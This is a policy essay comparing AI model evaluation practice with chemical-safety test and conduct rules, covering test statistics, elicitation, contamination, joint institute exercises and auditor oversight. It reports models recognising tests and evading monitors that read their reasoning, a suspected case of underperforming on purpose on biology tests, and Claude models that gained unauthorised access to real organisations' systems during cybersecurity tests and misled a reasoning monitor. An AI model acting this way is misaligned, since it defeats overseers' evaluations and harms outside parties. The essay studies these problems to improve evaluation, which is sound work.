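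SecureBio's next evaluation shows why an archive would be useful. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published in June 2026, gave the new model 68 percent on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies about 59 percent for GPT-5.5, but the April report gave 53.2, or about 56 without the questions that GPT-5.5 refused. OpenAI may have improved the model between the April checkpoint and the release, or SecureBio may have used different software or revised the questions. The June summary does not explain the difference. Someone with the archived answers, settings and question sets could quickly find the cause.

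Conduct rules would also have to cover who controls the published text, because arrangements differ and readers need to know which one applied, whatever the test was. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. SecureBio does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

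### What the error margins cover

The margins in SecureBio's results look very small for tests of this size. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two meanings of a score: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

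Running the same questions ten times reduces the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but it reduces the uncertainty about generalised accuracy much less, because no new questions are added. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, gives a rough upper limit on the uncertainty about generalised accuracy. For a score of 52 percent on the 322 virology questions, the limit is about 2.8 points, nine times the published margin. For the 96 questions in World Class Bio, it is about 5 points.

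SecureBio's main text does not define its margins of error, but they evidently apply only to accuracy on the fixed set of questions. They are suitable for comparing two models on the same test, but they do not show how precisely SecureBio measured a model's knowledge of virology in general. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, and it advises evaluators to state which of the two they are reporting. The test rule should include that advice, because the right calculation depends on what the questions are meant to represent.

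### Elicitation belongs to both rules

Separating test rules from conduct rules works less well for elicitation. If an evaluator gives the model better tools halfway through, a conduct rule can require the evaluator to record the change. But the change also alters what the evaluation measures, as a larger dose would in a chemical test.

The problem is clearest with computing budgets. According to OpenAI, UK AISI raised the budget in one cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. Test Guideline 471 recommends a top dose for the Ames test, but there is no agreed equivalent for tokens, so an evaluator who stops at 10 million has found only a lower limit on what the model can do. The test rule could require results at several budgets, much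 as the Ames test requires at least five doses, so that readers could see whether performance had levelled off.

The version of the model matters even more. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version that OpenAI planned to release refused the task outright, while a version without trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. Both results are correct, but the first shows what an ordinary user would get and the second shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The test rule must therefore specify which of these the evaluation is meant to measure.

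Fixing the whole set-up in advance would make scores comparable, but could also make them too low. GPT-5.5 does better on long cybersecurity tasks when its software condenses earlier work, keeping the useful parts. A test rule written before that technique existed would have left it out. METR handles this by using the same few harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it changed its evaluation software, it announced the change and tested the models again.

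FDA exempts dose-finding studies from GLP. An AI evaluator could similarly try out prompts and tools on practice tasks under light rules, then write the best set-up into a signed plan, run the real tasks, and report what it had tried. The plan could include a rule for continuing, such as repeatedly raising the budget tenfold until the score improves by less than two points. The up-and-down test for acute toxicity already uses a preset rule for when to continue testing.

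This would not stop results from going out of date. A rat study from 1997 still describes the same substance today, but a better harness can make a year-old model more capable without changing the model itself. An evaluation report would therefore need a date after which nobody should rely on a low score without testing the model again.

### Tests that a model may have seen

The OECD publishes its test methods so that any laboratory can use them, and publication does not change how a chemical behaves in a test. Publishing a full set of AI tasks could ruin the test, because the questions or close copies of them could end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory.

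SecureBio has several defences besides its private questions. It puts canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, into its tests and looks for tasks that may have leaked. Its contracts forbid developers from training on any part of its evaluations, and it does not give them the solutions to tests it runs privately for them. These measures depend partly on trust, because when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own service, the questions pass through the developer's computers.

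Another defence is to base questions on material too recent to be in the training data. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws had affected the scores of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, on a public test of hacking skill, so it built a new version of the test from flaws dated June to August 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Fresh material is scarce, though. With 21 results, each one makes up almost 5 percent of the test, and OpenAI will need new ones once the academics publish.

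NIST is trying to keep test data secret on a larger scale. In July 2026 it launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (NIST, 2026). Outside groups supply datasets that nobody else can get, and developers submit models for testing. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes to eventually have hundreds of tasks and datasets.

The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. None of the three tests is a hazard evaluation. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The programme shows that a government body can hold blind test data, but not yet that developers would submit their most capable models for tests of dangerous skills.

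If the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and a second laboratory cannot repeat the test without permission. Chemical regulators never had these problems. The best compromise is probably to publish the method and keep the questions secret. The test rule would set out the subjects, the number and difficulty of the questions, how experts reviewed them and how graders score the answers. A trusted body would hold the questions and replace them regularly. The coded reference chemicals in OECD validation studies serve a similar purpose. AI evaluators would also have to show that each new set was as hard as the last, since easier questions could otherwise explain a rise in scores.

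### Saturation and weak validation

Even a test that stays secret can become too easy. On ExploitBench, the public hacking test that OpenAI was worried about, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's skill, and the next model cannot score higher. The same two models scored 30.3 and 42.4 percent on a harder test, ExploitGym, so it can still be used to compare them.

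The virology test has reached its limit in a different way. GPT-5.5 scored only 52 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54 percent in its simpler set-up, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but both models beat every expert who took the test. Earlier OpenAI models had already done the same on SecureBio's other three sets. Comparing a model with experts used to indicate how worried to be, but it can no longer show further progress.

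Toxicologists can keep the same test for decades because chemicals, unlike AI models, do not improve. The OECD took more than three years to replace its lethal-dose test, whereas SecureBio had results on GPT-5.6 Sol less than three months after getting access to GPT-5.5. An AI test rule would need to state when to retire the test, such as when a model first scores above 95 percent. The rules on signatures and archives could stay the same.

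Weak validation is a more serious problem, and better record-keeping cannot solve it. Before the OECD adopts a method, laboratories normally compare its results with known effects. No one can safely check a biology test for AI models this way, because that would mean observing which models help people cause an epidemic.

Evaluators mostly have expert opinion. SecureBio and its partners developed the virology test with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The virologists' agreement is good evidence that the answers are right, but much weaker evidence that a high-scoring model would enable a novice to do the work, which also takes equipment, materials and manual skill.

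Developers still rely heavily on these tests. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They are popular partly because they are the only type that readers can easily compare across companies and over time.

Some evaluators have moved closer to real conditions. SecureBio's team has tried AI-written protocols in actual laboratories, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by one of its staff. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Such checks can show that written answers lead to working experiments. Whether those answers also lead to more harm depends on who has access to the model and what other obstacles they face.

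### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it, and this is becoming more common. Toxicologists often hide from their staff which animals received the chemical, but they don't need to keep the animals from recognising the experiment.

The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Evaluators look for signs of recognition largely in that reasoning, so a transcript without such signs is now weaker evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

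Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose on some of the biology tests, where its scores fell slightly. Mowshowitz admits that this worry comes more from a general suspicion than from the scores. The drop could also be due to chance or a real loss of skill. A reader could not distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, even with perfect records of how OpenAI obtained them.

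Conduct rules could still help a little by requiring evaluators to keep the model's reasoning along with its answers, search it for signs that the model recognized the test, and report how often they found any. The rest has to come from test design. Evaluators can make tasks more realistic, or run two versions that differ only in whether the model has a reason to hide its ability, as Apollo did with GPT-5.5. Realism gets harder as models improve, and no chemical test has needed a similar requirement.

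### The Anthropic incidents

In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a fictional network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The four incidents involved seven runs in all.

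Better hacking tasks, with fairer scoring and stronger human baselines, would have run on the same machines with the same internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed the error until July. Anthropic wrote that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal it sooner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would probably have had time to step in.

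GLP addresses this kind of misunderstanding by keeping one Study Director responsible even when several sites share a study. Under a similar rule, a named person would have had to confirm the network settings in the plan before the first run, and someone outside the project would have checked. The error also affected the data, because a model with internet access was not taking the test Anthropic thought it was giving.

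Anthropic discovered the incidents because it had kept transcripts of its runs. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 old runs. The two affected organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed anything. But the search missed a group of runs that had also been online, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A complete list of runs, like a GLP master schedule, would have made that omission easier to spot. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

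How the tests were conducted does not fully explain the incidents. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that Anthropic had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It still thought that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented the incidents. The tests also had a gap, because Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

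Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Evaluators must verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor runs as they happen, which are conduct rules for any test of this type. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, which is a matter of test design, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts must state what the model may and may not do, and Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions instead of claims about the environment. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open. This practice belongs in both sets of rules, since a prompt's wording also affects what the test measures.

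These practices go beyond GLP, which exists mainly to make data trustworthy and leaves protecting outsiders mostly to other laws. AI evaluators would need containment in their conduct rules because an AI system can act on the outside world during the test.

A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking. Anthropic later tried automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The checker would need to be independent of the people who run the evaluation, as GLP requires, and would also need evidence that does not come from the model, such as network records.

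## Whether AI should settle conduct rules before it agrees on tests

The FDA had conduct rules for safety studies in 1978, three years before OECD countries adopted a common set of test methods. AI regulators could follow the same order, agree on tests first, or write both sets of rules together. Each course has supporters, but no published proposal appears to apply GLP or the 1981 agreement to AI by name. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a footnote that lists REACH among other industries' evaluation rules. The comparison with chemicals is therefore an analogy that none of these supporters has endorsed.

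### The case for conduct rules first

AI tests can go out of date within months, but rules requiring evaluators to sign a plan, keep the transcripts and have an outsider check both would suit almost any test, so evaluators could start following them now. The records would also help in choosing tests later, since nobody can judge whether a test is reliable from scores reported without the settings used. Developers also cannot train a model to do well on an archiving rule, the way they can on a fixed set of questions.

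Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to check AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. The auditors would follow a standard process and write reports with a standard structure, but choose their own methods and measures. The international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES) has taken a similar approach in practice, leaving the choice of test to the evaluator in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

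The dispute over bisphenol A shows the weakness of this approach, because auditing Tyl's records could not settle whether the mice were sensitive enough. Good records of an AI test would likewise not show whether the test itself was adequate. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards of any kind could make people believe that someone is managing the risks, and that extra procedures could keep new evaluators out of a field that is short of skilled people. Signed plans and independent checks would take up a far larger share of a five-person group's resources than of a large developer's.

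### The case for shared tests first

A regulator mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, and whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Scores from different tests cannot show that, however good the records are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, blames a lack of technical standards for inconsistent research designs and results that are hard to compare. It wants better evaluation methods and tools to develop alongside those standards rather than after them.

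*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that even if countries disagree about whether evaluations should be compulsory, keeping them similar across regions would let companies work across borders more cheaply and help new ones enter the market. This is close to the OECD's reasoning on chemicals. The post is not an official plan and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views.

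The roadmap's five steps also go beyond shared tests, and the roadmap names no test that countries should adopt. The first step is to balance standard tests with ones adapted to different languages, cultures and uses. The others are to test throughout a system's life, train qualified examiners, fit evaluations to each company's role, and develop evaluations through an open international process.

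The main difficulty with putting tests first is that agreeing on them is slow. Chemical methods typically spend one to three years on the OECD's work plan, and an AI test could become too easy before countries agreed on it. Early agreement could also favour the wrong tests. NAAIMES warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that software can score easily, even if those are not the abilities they care about. An international standard could make that bias harder to correct.

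### The case for writing both together

The 1981 agreement covers only studies that met the rules for both the test and its conduct, and the Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessments suggests that AI evaluations need both kinds of rules too. An expert who reviews a test's design may notice that a biological weapons test measures general knowledge of microbiology, but will miss errors that arise only when someone runs it. Repeating the test can expose those errors, but an exact repeat of a badly designed test will still measure the wrong thing.

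Paskov and colleagues would have one EU taskforce set standards both for evaluations and for the people who carry them out. One objection is that useful conduct rules would have to wait for agreement on tests, which takes longer to reach. This objection is weaker if the taskforce can start with a few tests and add more later, as the OECD did.

### What the joint testing exercises found

The network has run several joint exercises since 2024, and they are the best evidence of what happens when institutes in different countries try to share a test. In the first, according to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and a set of questions in 14 languages. They knew at least two of the tests were probably too easy, but they wanted practice in working together more than new results. Singapore, Japan and the United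 Kingdom led a second exercise on whether results change with the language of the test, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, with results in July 2025, tested AI agents. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and institutes in other countries translated the tasks and graded the answers. Human graders judged that one model behaved safely in about 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in about 14 to 35 percent.

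These figures show how much graders differ, but not how much laboratories differ, because one institute ran the main tests. Two AI models graded the answers alongside the human graders and disagreed with them in 15 to 41 percent of cases. In the Japanese team's comparison, human graders passed one model on 66 percent of the English tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions, while an AI grader passed it on 26 percent. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The institutes would have to agree on a scoring rule to settle that disagreement, because keeping better records would not resolve it.

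The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two other models. They began with the same settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of test had the largest effect on success, while rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped either. But the British institute saw large gains in another cybersecurity test when it raised the limit to 100 million tokens, so a limit that is more than enough for one model and test can be far too low for another.

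The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other, a mistake that GLP-style quality assurance could have caught. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse as the institutes raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, and that Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model F did worse and Model E was unaffected.

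### The same test in Singapore and Korea

The most useful comparison between laboratories is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026). The Singaporean and Korean institutes each designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 on the same three models, ten times per model. In one scenario, an agent had to send outside partners a summary of a meeting without revealing that its company was considering suing them. The institutes used the same AI grader and criteria but built their testing software separately.

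The table shows how often each model met every criterion for both doing the task correctly and protecting the data.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 3.3 |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 4.7 |
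| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.9 |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points, which is encouraging for software built separately. The sixth pair's gap of 23.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is only about 9 points. But a gap that large is more likely to occur by chance among six comparisons than in a single one.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Both institutes found that Model B almost always protected the data in these scenarios, so they differed mainly on whether it did the work correctly. It met 91.3 percent of the individual criteria for correctness in Singapore and 85.6 percent in Korea, a gap of less than 6 points. A run fails if it misses even one criterion, so the gap was much larger when whole runs were scored.

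The treatment of unfinished runs also affects the results. Singapore excluded 17 runs of the Korean scenarios because they reached its step limit, while Korea excluded none for this reason. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, its results for the three models would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, and the largest gap on the Korean scenarios would have shrunk from 4.7 points to 1.7. A shared test needs a rule for unfinished runs, as it does for refusals.

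The institutes even disagreed about which model was better at the Korean tasks. In Singapore's results, Model B met 93.5 percent of the criteria for correctness and Model A met 86.4 percent. In Korea's results, Model A met 90.2 percent and Model B met 84.5 percent. A company choosing between the two models could have chosen differently depending on which institute it consulted.

The set-ups differed in how the agent communicated with a simulated user, played by another AI model. In Singapore the two took turns, while in Korea the agent had to use a tool to ask the user a question. The institutes also used different tools and limits. They kept these differences on purpose, so the exercise cannot show which ones changed the scores. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on separately built software, even with the same test data.

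This evidence supports writing both sets of rules. Good records alone would not have made the scores agree, because the two institutes had, in effect, run slightly different tests. But without a count of the unfinished runs, nobody could have worked out how much those runs mattered. People also read a tenth of the transcripts and found simulated users inventing facts or behaving as if they were the agent. The evidence is limited, because it comes from two institutes and 12 office tasks, none of which tested a skill such as making a weapon.

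The missing quality is portability, which Paskov and colleagues had already called for in 2024, alongside the three qualities that the EU's code of practice now requires. An evaluation is portable if different institutions can easily run it on their own equipment. Shared software could make this possible, but a fault in that software would then affect every laboratory, and their results would agree because they shared the fault. Occasional tests on separately built software, like the one in Singapore and Korea, would therefore still be worthwhile.

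### What the institutes have not agreed

The network discussed its differences at a meeting in San Diego in 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions:

- Should evaluators use risk models, which explain how the thing they measure could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short?
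- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, which combine a model with other software?

Information sharing and templates are matters of reporting, so starting with conduct rules would not avoid every disagreement. Still, the institutes have agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, publish methods that others can in principle repeat, and check the quality of their work even when resources are limited. They give reading transcripts as an example of a quality check but do not require the reader to be independent. They have also agreed on aims for test design, such as considering different languages, but not on particular tests.

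UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members' papers on three of the five questions: priorities, information sharing and whole systems. The French institute, for example, advises evaluators to first identify the decision their work will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The list has no paper on templates or risk models, and the gap on risk models is more serious for shared tests. Unless evaluators can explain how a high score in virology could lead to harm, they have little basis for choosing one virology test over another.

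### Who would inspect evaluators and judge the results

Three proposals for AI divide up the work of GLP inspectors and receiving authorities in different ways.

| Proposal | Who would set the rules | Who would check evaluators | Who would act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU taskforce | Independent experts | The same taskforce | The EU's AI Office |
| Graded audits | An overseer of auditors, with government approval | The overseer | Companies, customers, insurers and regulators |
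| International consortium | Developers and outside evaluators | The consortium | The consortium would help coordinate a response |

The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues propose would belong to one of two bodies created by the AI Act, the scientific panel or the advisory forum. The panel must be independent of industry, while the forum could include industry experts. The taskforce would update its standards and review outside evaluators about once a year. It would also audit evaluations by developers, outside groups and the AI Office. The European Commission has since appointed a panel of experts, which could in principle take on this work.

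The AI Office already resembles a receiving authority. It can demand safety measures, take a model off the market, impose fines and run its own evaluations. The taskforce would therefore give the office some outside scrutiny. But the taskforce would also write the test standards and decide who was fit to use them. The OECD keeps those jobs apart so that an inspector has no stake in defending a particular test. Paskov and colleagues add that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries or keep up with AI progress.

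Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all leading AI developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

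A level of assurance indicates how far to trust an audit's findings, not how dangerous the model is, so an audit at the highest level could conclude that a model is unsafe. GLP status is similar, but it mostly indicates whether a laboratory complies, without grading it by level. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would suit AI models better than a certificate that lasts for years.

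A non-profit body would oversee private auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This is the closest of the three to a GLP inspectorate. Its weakness is that an auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

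*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of the three proposals, proposes a consortium of developers and outside evaluators. At the time, the paper could list only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, and those working with the leading developers seemed to look only at the most extreme dangers. A consortium could spread the work more evenly and help evaluators share knowledge. It would also give developers a role in running the body that accredits their examiners, much as if pesticide makers helped to manage a GLP inspectorate. That may be tolerable for drafting test methods, because developers have useful expertise, but it is a poor arrangement for inspection.

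The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own group, sees a more modest role for outside assessors. In its description, developers choose when to bring them in and how deeply they look, and outside assessments do not replace internal ones. The Forum also warns that exact replication may be impossible if it would reveal company secrets. GLP inspectors do not need the laboratory's invitation, and they normally check a study against its records without repeating it.

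Any inspectorate also needs evaluations that the law requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but only four of them are binding and require an evaluation or audit. Two of these four apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act. Self-assessment was the most common form of evaluation. In most of these jurisdictions, an inspector would have few compulsory evaluations to inspect.

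### No duty to accept another country's results

No government appears to be obliged to accept another's AI test results. The network's members test models together and publish shared advice, but neither commits a regulator to rely on a foreign evaluation. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the EU's AI Office and UK AISI, contains the nearest proposal. It suggests aligning how the two bodies set and measure risk thresholds, with the aim of "mutual risk measurement recognition".

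That would go further than the chemical agreement in one respect. A threshold is a judgement about how much risk is too much, and countries that accept each other's chemical data still make that judgement themselves. The EU and the United Kingdom could more easily agree to accept each other's measurements while setting different limits.

Politics may make even that difficult. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, and the EU hopes its own law will become the global benchmark. A foreign regulator can hardly accept a classified result as it would a chemical study, because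 it cannot see the method or ask anyone to audit the records.

Mutual acceptance would also bring different savings for AI than for chemicals. Repeating a long rat study uses hundreds of animals and takes years, while a second laboratory can often repeat an AI test in days and may learn something, as Singapore and Korea did. Access to unreleased models is scarcer than laboratory time. If ten governments each wanted to test a model before its release, the developer would have to give ten teams access to a version with reduced safeguards, and each team would add to the risk of a leak or an accident. Mutual acceptance would be most useful for these pre-release tests, but they are also the tests governments are least willing to leave to others.

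The EU and South Korea would be a sensible pair to try it first, since both place binding evaluation duties on developers and belong to the network. They could begin with one test, agree on its software and scoring, and audit each other's records before either promised to accept the other's results.
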